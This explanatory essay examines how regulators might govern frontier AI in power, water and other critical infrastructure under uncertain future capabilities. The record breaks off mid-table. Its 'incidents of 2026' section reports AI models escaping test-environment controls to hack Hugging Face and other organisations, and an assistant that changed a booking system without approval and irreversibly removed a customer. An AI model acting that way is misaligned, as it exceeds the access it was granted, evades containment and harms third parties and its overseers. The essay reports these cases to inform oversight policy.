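# Regulating the Use of Frontier AI in Critical Infrastructure Under Uncertainty About Its Future Capabilities

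## How is frontier AI used in critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or national security, such as power grids, water supply, nuclear plants, hospitals, railways and payment networks. The companies and public bodies that run them have controlled physical processes by computer for decades, and many have used simple forms of artificial intelligence (AI) for years. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also begun to try frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time and the agents built on them. Agents are programs that let a model carry out a series of actions by itself. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish frontier AI from narrow AI by its ability to adapt to a situation, reason across different sources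 of information and use outside tools. Governments have to decide what these systems may do inside a power station or a waterworks, although nobody can reliably predict what the models will be able to do in two or five years.

Rules on AI in critical infrastructure usually distinguish the operator from the developer. The operator, which laws often call the deployer, runs the infrastructure and uses the AI. The developer trains the model and makes it available. They are seldom the same company. Most British operators buy their AI instead of building it, according to *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper by techUK, the trade body for the country's technology companies.

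### What counts as critical

The usual legal definition of critical infrastructure in the United States, from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, covers physical or virtual systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy divides these into 16 sectors. Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, an essay from a market-oriented think tank, makes the common complaint that this definition covers almost anything. The official profile of the chemicals sector includes cosmetics, perfumes and bookbinding. The commercial facilities sector includes casinos, hotels and some 2.1 million office buildings and shops. By the government's figures, three of the 16 sectors make up more than half of the US economy.

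The list of critical infrastructure is broad because officials drew it up after the attacks of September 2001 to help agencies and firms share information about threats. Breadth does little harm for that purpose, but it matters more for regulation. A rule for "AI in critical infrastructure" that used the same definition could cover a driverless taxi or the software that manages cooling in a data centre.

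Looking at the use instead of the sector helps. A high-consequence use is one in which an AI error could directly cause deaths, major physical damage or a long loss of an essential service. A water company's billing chatbot falls outside that description and an AI that sets the chlorine dose falls inside it, though both belong to the same company in the same sector. (The EU's AI Act makes a similar cut with the term "safety component", a part that directly protects infrastructure, people or property from physical harm.)

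### The Purdue model

Most high-consequence uses involve operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes, as opposed to office IT. Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to rank an industrial site's equipment from 0 to 5 by its distance from the physical process.

In a plant that disinfects drinking water with chlorine, a level 0 sensor in the outlet pipe measures how much chlorine remains in the water, and a pump injects more. At level 1, a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) compares the reading with a target and adjusts the pump's speed. At level 2, control room staff watch the readings on the screens of a supervisory control system (SCADA), respond to alarms and change the target when the river water changes. Level 3 serves the whole site and includes the historian, a database that holds years of readings.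 Levels 4 and 5 are the business network, which handles billing, purchasing and email. Readings pass up through the levels and commands pass down. Operators put barriers between the business network and the other levels so that an intruder in the email system cannot reach the pump.

The most detailed public account of where AI fits on the ladder is joint guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies. In the table below, the middle column applies the levels to the water plant, and the right-hand column gives the agencies' examples.

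| Level | In the water plant | Established and potential AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump | Source of the readings from which predictive models learn |
| 1 | PLC | Small predictive models that spot local anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA screens, alarms | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3 | Historian, site-wide planning | Predictive maintenance; recommendations that support staff decisions |
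| 4 and 5 | Billing, purchasing, email | Language models and agents for office workflows; analysis of OT and IT data together to find threats |

According to the agencies' summary, machine learning is typically used at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps with data exported from lower levels. Some tools have started to give AI assistants access to level 2 information. EPRI (2026), the research institute of the US electricity industry, offers a free test version of aLLarMa, an assistant that answers control-room staff's plain-English questions about alarms and network data with summaries and priorities. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents eGridGPT, developed by a US laboratory, and an alarm tool that runs its AI model on the premises. Demonstrations of such tools are weak evidence that any control room relies on them.

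### Advising, writing and acting

An AI's position between information and physical action is a better guide to what it can affect than the level at which it runs. For example, a language model on an office laptop at level 4 can write a new program for the PLC, and that program controls the dosing pump as soon as an engineer loads it.

An AI that advises gives staff information or recommendations, and a person decides what to do. aLLarMa belongs here.

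AI used for writing produces or changes the software and settings that staff rely on, such as PLC code, alarm thresholds or the digital model of a grid. The agencies expect equipment vendors to release more "intelligent devices" with AI for engineering and modifying controls. Some staff already use public chatbots for code without telling anyone, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. The US utility Duke Energy uses AI on the border between advising and writing, with agents that help carry out its interconnection studies, which assess whether the grid can take a new power plant or large customer. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, the agents prepare data and run parts of the workflow, conventional software simulates the physics, and engineers make the final decisions. Amazon's cloud business, which sells the service, says data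 preparation fell from about two weeks to hours. An engineer who checks only the finished study could still miss a mistake the agents made in its inputs.

An AI that acts sends commands directly to equipment. The closest examples in ordinary use are the small predictive models on some modern programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The frontier AI examples that utilities and their suppliers were publicising in 2026 still kept a person between the model and the equipment.

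Under the joint guidance, operators should handle these positions differently. AI recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Where AI updates control logic, the agencies want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or predetermined points at which a person steps in. Where AI directly influences control, they urge caution because a problem can escalate before staff notice it.

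Why the position matters so much is easiest to see with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose a model recommends a wrong chlorine dose once in every 1,000 answers. As an adviser it answers ten questions a day, and an engineer who compares each answer with a laboratory sample catches 99 errors out of 100. One bad dose then gets through about every 27 years. Now connect the same model to the pump and let it decide once a minute, with nobody checking. It makes 1,440 decisions a day and gets more than one of them wrong. The model is no worse than before. (A fixed limit in the PLC would still block an extreme dose, which is one reason plants have such limits.)

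But the adviser's good record depends on the engineer. If the engineer grows used to accepting the answers and catches only half of the errors, the interval shrinks from 27 years to 200 days. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario of this kind on an electricity grid. A transmission company uses a vendor's assistant to sort incidents and support decisions, and the assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and vendor notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure, and a tired employee with too many alarms and too little time carries it out. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which slows the recovery. The employee, not the assistant, operates the switch, so limiting AI to advice is a much weaker safeguard when staff lack the time or the independent information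 to disagree.

A more reliable model also helps, since it makes fewer errors to catch, but an operator can fix the model's position by design. The electricity industry has started to sort AI on roughly that basis. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) catalogues AI uses for utilities by four levels of consequence and separately grades whether the technology is ready. EPRI is building a risk framework with autonomy levels and tiers of use, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. More than 25 organisations have joined the initiative as founding members, including NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

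### Predictive models and general-purpose models

Much of what utilities call AI is old technology. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024) dates the scanning of security logs for anomalies to the 1990s and notes that operators have long used systems that forecast and find patterns in data.

The oldest automation follows rules that engineers write in a PLC, and anyone who can read them can work out how the controller will respond to a given input. A predictive model learns its rule from data instead, but its task is still narrow, such as estimating the probability of failure from vibration readings, so operators can define good performance in advance. The joint guidance includes a fictional case in which an operator wants to detect generator failures 30 days ahead. Success means 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, with few false alarms.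 Staff can check the model's warnings against later failures.

A general-purpose language model is not limited to one task. It can take any text and return any text, and its engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. It can also produce plausible falsehoods. An operator that tests a model on summarising shift logs learns little about how it will answer a question about which valve to close, and someone on shift will eventually ask it that question. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

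However, many predictive models are as hard to explain as language models, and their accuracy falls when the plant changes and new data no longer resemble their training data. The distinction between the types is also not always clear. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* describes "grid foundation models" at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which learn from voltages, power flows and frequencies instead of text. Hendrik Hamann, the laboratory's chief AI scientist for innovation, science and security, says they can run connection studies in minutes that now take months or years, and could let grid staff examine far more than the handful of scenarios they analyse today. These models can be used for many tasks within their field but not outside it, and they are still at the research stage.

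### What operators had adopted by 2026

In October 2024 Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) in operational technology (OT). They attributed the limited use of AI in OT partly to fear of causing errors in critical equipment. They could not tell how many organisations in finance, energy and water used AI, or for what. The US Department of Energy's summary did not specify whether the AI systems it described were generative or traditional.

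Two years later the surveys are more numerous, but few of them measure what a regulator would want to know.

The figures for predictive tools are the easiest to believe, though they don't measure the use of frontier AI. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and equipment monitoring. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) similarly names forecasting and maintenance priorities as the current applications.

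In an S&P Global survey, 35% of energy and utility companies call generative AI "fully integrated" across the organisation, and 27% say the same of agentic AI. The figures are lower for rules-based AI (24%) and pattern recognition (23%), which the industry has had for far longer. Respondents were most likely thinking of office assistants that every employee can open, so the 35% probably doesn't measure how many control rooms use generative AI.

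Other surveys are harder to interpret because of their wording or their sponsors. Nozomi Networks and BlastWave's *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports research that two security vendors helped pay for. It found that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, a category broad enough to include nearly everyone, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several purposes. National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026) comes from a venture fund that invests in AI start-ups. It found that 78% of US utility innovation leaders were deploying at least one AI application to manage requests for grid connections, and that 84% of organisations need more than a year to take a project from pilot to full rollout, up from 66% in 2024. The second finding is more useful, and it goes against the fund's interest.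 A gap of a year or more gives regulators some time before a trial becomes routine use.

Independent studies tend to be small. NEETRAC (2026), an electricity research centre, surveyed seven utilities and five manufacturers in April 2025 about barriers to using AI. The barriers included doubts about reliability, old equipment and gaps in SCADA data. A sample of twelve organisations can help identify barriers but is too small to estimate an adoption rate. Official figures from outside the United States are even broader. Eurostat found that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, as reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, but this figure counts any use by any kind of firm.

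Evidence about AI use is weakest for the water sector. Crichton and colleagues found no current or near-term examples of AI in the sector's IT or operational technology, but some of the sources they examined were out of date. techUK says that AI already supports British water systems, and asks the government to map where AI is deployed across critical infrastructure and who is responsible for it.

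Some American regulators are asking utilities directly how they use AI rather than waiting for surveys. On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report twice a year on how they use AI and which types they use, machine learning or generative, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days of the order. The commission already knew that utilities used AI for facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The order covers electricity, gas and water utilities, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (2026). In October Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked their state's regulator for a similar inquiry. The attorney general's office knew that utilities were using AI, but the extent was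 not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

Such reports are limited by what operators know about their own systems. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, so a utility may be running models that no one there chose. The joint guidance advises operators to make vendors disclose this AI. Records of what the models do are also weak. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

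## How far can future AI capabilities be predicted?

An engineer designing a flood wall for a waterworks can use decades of river gauge readings to estimate how often the water will rise above a given height. The estimate may be wrong, but another engineer with the same readings would reach a similar one. Economists use the term "risk" for situations like this, where the odds are known. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the possible futures, their probabilities or how to value them. More data helps much less there, because the experts disagree about how to interpret it.

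Forecasters have predicted frontier AI's performance on well-defined tests fairly well a year ahead. But over the two to five years that matter for regulating power stations, they disagree about how AI progress itself works, so deep uncertainty is the better description.

### The forecasting record

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives encouraging evidence by comparing forecasts for 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On simple tasks at a computer, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

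Forecasts for 2026 were much less accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. The table gives some of the results.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
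| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
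| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel but did not expect AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

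Some forecasts erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and estimated that real progress in 2025 was about 65% of its pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. So a regulator can't simply move experts' dates earlier.

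Todd's explanation for the misses applies well beyond mathematics tests. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and Todd often guessed halfway between the faster and slower trends. When something grows by repeated doubling, a small error in the growth rate soon becomes a large error in the result. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives an example. Their earlier median estimate was that the length of software task AI can handle doubled every 5.5 months. A few months later, Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months, and both estimates were reasonable readings of the same chart. Over two years, the length grows by a factor of about 21 under the first estimate and 64 under the second. Over five years, the two results differ by a factor of 17.

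The last row of the table may matter most to a regulator. Forecasters correctly expected the economy to carry on much as before, even while the models far exceeded expectations. This fits the slow rollouts that National Grid Partners found among utilities. A utility's use of AI is probably easier to predict than AI's capabilities.

### 2027 or 2040

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The November update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do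 all white-collar work before 2028.

Their biggest single reason was a report by METR, a research group that measures what AI can do. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was running at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues work this out as a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. The most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November. They could not settle why the model was wrong. Yet one of their new forecasts comes from the same model, after discarding the runs that did not match METR's estimate. (Simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.)

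Outsiders cannot check the METR estimate. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

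Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features him opposite Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Comparing 2040 with 2027 exaggerates their disagreement, because the 2027 date is for automating AI research, a much smaller step than automating all work. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that a runaway acceleration will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

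Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about a feedback loop in which better AI finds ways to get more research out of the same computers, and that research produces better AI. Kokotajlo expects the loop to keep going once AI does the research. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to assign that a high probability when the supply of computers is fixed and data is limited. Past test scores can't settle the disagreement because no one has yet seen the loop run without human researchers.

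A regulator would be unwise to rely on a single forecast of when the crucial developments in AI will come. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers a plan bad if it needs more time than there would be if the crucial events came in 2027, and equally bad if it fails when they come later. This is also a sound, though demanding, test for rules on AI in power stations.

### Progress is uneven

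Even a correct forecast of average capability would leave out much of what an operator needs to know. The best illustration comes from inside an AI company, where staff have every reason to use the tools well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success depended heavily on the kind of work:

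| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Being able to supervise a training run did not mean the agents could start one, although we might expect that of a person. Control room staff should likewise not assume that an AI system that can do one task can also do a related one.

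OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to give its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Work that looked finished also sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Such mistakes would be awkward for a utility because its engineers would have to find them before they could correct them.

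The results also depend on the success rate required. At 80% success, METR's chart of software tasks puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at tasks of about four hours in early 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from company data that, on real research work, models reach 80% only on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Naam's comparison still suggests that tidy tests overstate what the models can do in practice. An 80% success rate is also very low for a system that controls physical equipment such as valves.

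### Average scores and rare failures

Plants have to worry about errors that happen once in many thousands of decisions, and a better average score is little evidence of how often those occur, partly because measuring rare errors takes so many trials. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent trials, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. A perfect score on a 300-question test is therefore compatible with one error in every 100 answers. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 trials without an error, and has to start again whenever the developer changes the model.

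Those trials must also resemble the conditions in which the plant will use the model. Dangerous conditions are rare, such as a sensor freezing during a storm when half the staff cannot reach the site. In a hypothetical example, one decision in 10,000 is made under such abnormal conditions. The old model errs in one of every 1,000 ordinary decisions and one of every ten abnormal ones. A new model halves the ordinary error rate but gets one in five abnormal decisions wrong. Its overall error rate is almost 50% lower, so any ordinary benchmark would rank it above the old model, even though it is twice as likely to be wrong in an emergency.

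Nobody knows how often upgrades really behave like this. The point is that the average can't rule it out.

### The incidents of 2026

More capable models can also fail in different ways. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during internal tests of hacking skill in July 2026, the company's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. No one had told the models to do any of this. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

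The tests ran with reduced safeguards and asked the models to hack, so they are weak evidence of how often an assistant in a control room would do something similar. Operators can learn more from two details: the models rarely gave up, and they mostly discussed tasks that had defeated every earlier attempt. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the incident came from those 198. An agent ordered to restore a water supply could also face a task with no permitted solution.

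People were also slow to understand what was going on, even at OpenAI, which has far more AI specialists than any water company. An OpenAI team saw some of the behaviour in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what it meant, and the tests resumed. Investigators discovered the full picture only after an alert on 19 July. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including freely available ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

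Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own. Its model had reached the internet from a partner's test environment and compromised the infrastructure of three organisations, according to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore.

A much smaller case is closer to what operators do. In August the Australian government's cyber agency, ASD (2026), described an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo this. The assistant was fulfilling an ordinary booking request, and nobody was testing its hacking skills. In a plant, the equivalent would be an agent that meets its target for pressure or output by changing a setting that no one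 had thought to forbid.

### What a regulator can still know

The plant's physical limits can be predicted without knowing what future AI will be able to do. Suppose the chlorine pump at the waterworks from the previous section can deliver at most 300 grams an hour into a flow of 100 cubic metres an hour. The water then cannot receive more than 3 milligrams per litre, whether the command comes from an employee, a faulty controller or a future AI model. An engineer can calculate this limit today, and it will still hold in five years if the pump and flow stay the same. If the plant fits a pump ten times as large, the maximum dose will be ten times higher, and the regulator can know that too.

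The effects of operating other equipment can also be known in advance. Opening a breaker cuts off the customers it feeds, and the utility knows how many there are. Connecting a large generator while it is out of step with the grid can wreck the machine. Nuclear engineers can calculate what happens if a valve sticks open or a coolant pump stops, whatever the cause. The time available to correct a mistake also varies. If a town has a day's supply of treated water in its tanks, staff have hours to notice a bad decision, while trouble on an electricity grid can spread in seconds.

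These limits hold only under stated conditions. If the flow through the waterworks drops to 10 cubic metres an hour and the pump keeps running at full speed, the dose rises to 30 milligrams per litre. The worst result often comes from several devices doing the wrong thing together, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of devices. A regulator can be fairly confident about the damage an AI could do through one pump, but even engineers who know each piece of equipment well may not have worked out the worst case for an agent with access to every pump, valve and alarm on the site.

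## Should regulators act before they know what AI will be able to do?

A regulator could write rules on AI now, with partial knowledge, or wait until operators have more experience with it. Governments have faced the same choice with nuclear power, cars and synthetic chemicals, and there is a well-known account of why both options tend to go wrong.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar who studied decisions about technology, set out the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can control it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control "has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on technology policy often cite this passage but seldom discuss the rest of the argument, which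 is largely about why control gets harder and how to prevent that.

A technology becomes harder to control over time because other things adjust to it, a process Collingridge called entrenchment. Suppose a water company starts using an AI assistant to recommend chlorine doses. In the first year, the staff who used to set the doses are still there, and the company could stop using the assistant in an afternoon. Five years later, those people have retired, the company has built a smaller control room, and its budget relies on the savings. The plant now depends on the assistant, though no one decided that it should. A regulator who then finds a fault can still order the company to switch the assistant off, but the order may interrupt the water supply.

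Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners built extra capacity in case demand grew, and demand then grew because consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply. The same could happen with staffing. A utility might hire fewer engineers because it expects AI to do their work, and then need the AI because it has too few engineers.

Since some decisions will be mistaken, Collingridge preferred those that are cheap to correct. The "control cost" of a decision is the cost of correcting it. When nobody knows that cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure all make mistakes harder to correct, and power stations and water networks usually have all four.

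Regulators have often escaped the dilemma, though. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of experience and describes the conditions that helped. Sometimes a new technology does harm in a familiar way, so regulators can control the pollutant without fully understanding the process that emits it. In other cases the danger is confined to a few sites under strict control. Engineers could not reliably calculate the odds of a nuclear accident, but competent organisations ran the plants and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. The industry built in several layers of protection without waiting for better estimates. Civil aviation and large electricity grids belong to the same group. (A few decades may be too short to prove that rare catastrophes are under control, as the article acknowledges.)

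The article also lists AI among the technologies that are hard to control because one name covers many different things. Rules based on the name can restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. AI is just as ill-defined in a waterworks, but the harm from too much chlorine is well understood, and the plant already has an inspector. The dilemma is therefore milder for AI in infrastructure than for AI in general, at least as long as the AI can cause harm only through the plant's own equipment.

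### The case for acting early

People usually learn to use a technology safely by making mistakes, which works only if they can recover from them. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators made manufacturers clean them up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts such cases as successes only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Regulators can't assume that a power grid won't fail that way. If an AI wrecks a large generator, the utility may wait a year or more for a replacement, and any deaths would be irreversible.

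Human mistakes tend to happen at one plant at a time, but if fifty water companies use the same model, a faulty update could give all fifty the same wrong answer on the same night, leaving none able to lend the others staff or water.

Growing dependence on AI is another reason to act early. A rule that every plant must be able to run without AI costs little while the people who used to run it that way still work there. After they leave, the company has to recruit and train replacements, and it will rightly tell the regulator that the rule has become expensive. Utilities tend to adopt AI slowly, so many of them could probably still comply at low cost.

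Support for precaution comes partly from past cases in which officials ignored early warnings and allowed avoidable damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Politics can also delay regulation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that many researchers expect governments to accept costly AI rules only after a harmful incident or a near miss. Officials would then be writing the rules in the weeks after a blackout, for example. Winter and Bullock (2026) oppose strict early rules but share this concern. In *Radical Optionality*, they argue that an unprepared government is likely to regulate too harshly or incompetently, and that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years.

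### The case for waiting

Early rules can quickly become obsolete. SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in the summer of 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but Winter and Bullock point out that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. They also cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which dealt with home taping just before personal computers replaced it.

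People also change their behavior to avoid a rule. Toner and Fist, reporting on workshops that two Washington think tanks held in 2023, note that US banks must report transactions above $10,000 and that many customers responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. They expected AI developers to avoid limits on computing power in a similar way. They also thought it premature to write tests of AI models into law because experts had not agreed on a set of tests, and recommended that the government first require developers to report what they were building.

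Regulation can become entrenched, just as technology can. A bad rule can be hard to remove once companies have invested in complying with it and officials have built careers around enforcing it.

Restrictions also prevent benefits, and these losses are easy to overlook because people rarely investigate whether a banned tool would have prevented an accident. Nuclear power is the usual example. Winter and Bullock think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution because regulation made nuclear energy too expensive to replace dirtier fuels. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate of 13,200 US deaths from coal-fired generation in 2010 alone, yet presents nuclear regulation as a success because so few people have died in nuclear accidents. Both views could be right if strict rules kept reactors safe but also prolonged the use of coal, although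 it is hard to say how much of nuclear power's cost comes from regulation.

The remaining argument for waiting to regulate is that operators learn from use, and a ban produces no incident reports. Showing that an assistant's error rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 error-free trials. At ten questions a day, one waterworks would need 82 years to complete them, while a hundred plants that pooled their records would need 300 days. This argument supports limited use more than unlimited use, because an engineer who checks each recommendation against a laboratory sample can catch and record an error before it causes harm. Without that check, the company may not learn of the error until a hospital reports that people are ill.

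Regulators face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench weak measures, and waiting may leave people exposed to harm. Xavier (2026), who adopts the term in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends acting on the best available evidence, stating the uncertainties openly and revising the controls as evidence accumulates. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how strict the controls should be at the start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the choice of a decision-making approach under high uncertainty among the field's unsolved questions. Decision theorists have proposed several rules, which give different answers even in a very simple case.

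### A hypothetical example

A regulator has to choose one ten-year policy for AI in the control rooms of waterworks. It could ban AI, allow it without restriction, or allow only bounded use, in which the AI's authority is limited, observable and reversible and the waterworks can run without it. The AI may turn out to be reliable, uneven (good on ordinary days but poor in emergencies), or hazardous (occasionally causing a disaster if nothing stops it). The numbers below are invented. Zero means carrying on as now, and 100 is the full benefit of unrestricted use if the AI is reliable.

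| Policy | AI proves reliable | AI proves uneven | AI proves hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | -10 |
| Bounded use | 60 | 40 | -30 |
| Unrestricted use | 100 | -50 | -1,000 |

The ban still loses 10 in the hazardous case because some staff would use chatbots without telling anyone.

### Choosing by the worst case

Abraham Wald, who developed the theory of choosing by the worst outcome, studied minimax strategies in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). These strategies minimize the largest possible loss. When the table shows gains instead of losses, the same idea is called maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst result is best. The worst results here are -10 for the ban, -30 for bounded use and -1,000 for unrestricted use, so a regulator who follows maximin bans the AI.

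In the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) defends early AI regulation using maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Tokson argues that officials should not wait for exact odds when a new technology carries a serious risk of catastrophe, since they already act on rough estimates for pandemics and climate change. *AI Snake Oil* holds that nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction from AI because it has no precedent. Tokson replies that forecasters can break the event into parts that do have precedents, such as machines overtaking people at particular tasks or one species displacing another, and multiply the estimates. This still leaves wide room for disagreement, because if each of three parts could have a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%.

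The main objection to Tokson's argument concerns its use of maximin. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, says the rule is generally a bad one for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off. In the example, if bounded use were worth 6,000 instead of 60 in the reliable case, a regulator following maximin would still choose the ban, giving up 6,000 to avoid an extra loss of 20. Tokson's own policy is much milder than a ban. Tokson's article calls SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers, a small step in the right direction.

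Sunstein does allow that maximin may make sense when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. That fairly describes frontier AI over five years, so Sunstein's objection weakens Tokson's case without defeating it. The objection is strongest where a restriction would also give up very large gains.

Another difficulty is that a cautious policy has worst cases too. Sunstein, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that anyone who tries to take precautions against every risk will end up forbidding every step, including doing nothing. Suppose the table had a fourth column for a storm in which AI would have kept the water running, with payoffs of -200 under the ban, -50 under bounded use and -20 under unrestricted use. The ban's worst result would then be -200, and maximin would favour bounded use. The policy that maximin favours therefore depends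 on which disasters the table includes.

### Choosing by regret

Under minimax regret, a regulator picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a policy's result is than the best the regulator could have had. If the AI proves reliable, unrestricted use would have been the best choice, worth 100, so a regulator who banned the AI and got 0 has a regret of 100.

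| Policy | Regret if reliable | Regret if uneven | Regret if hazardous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
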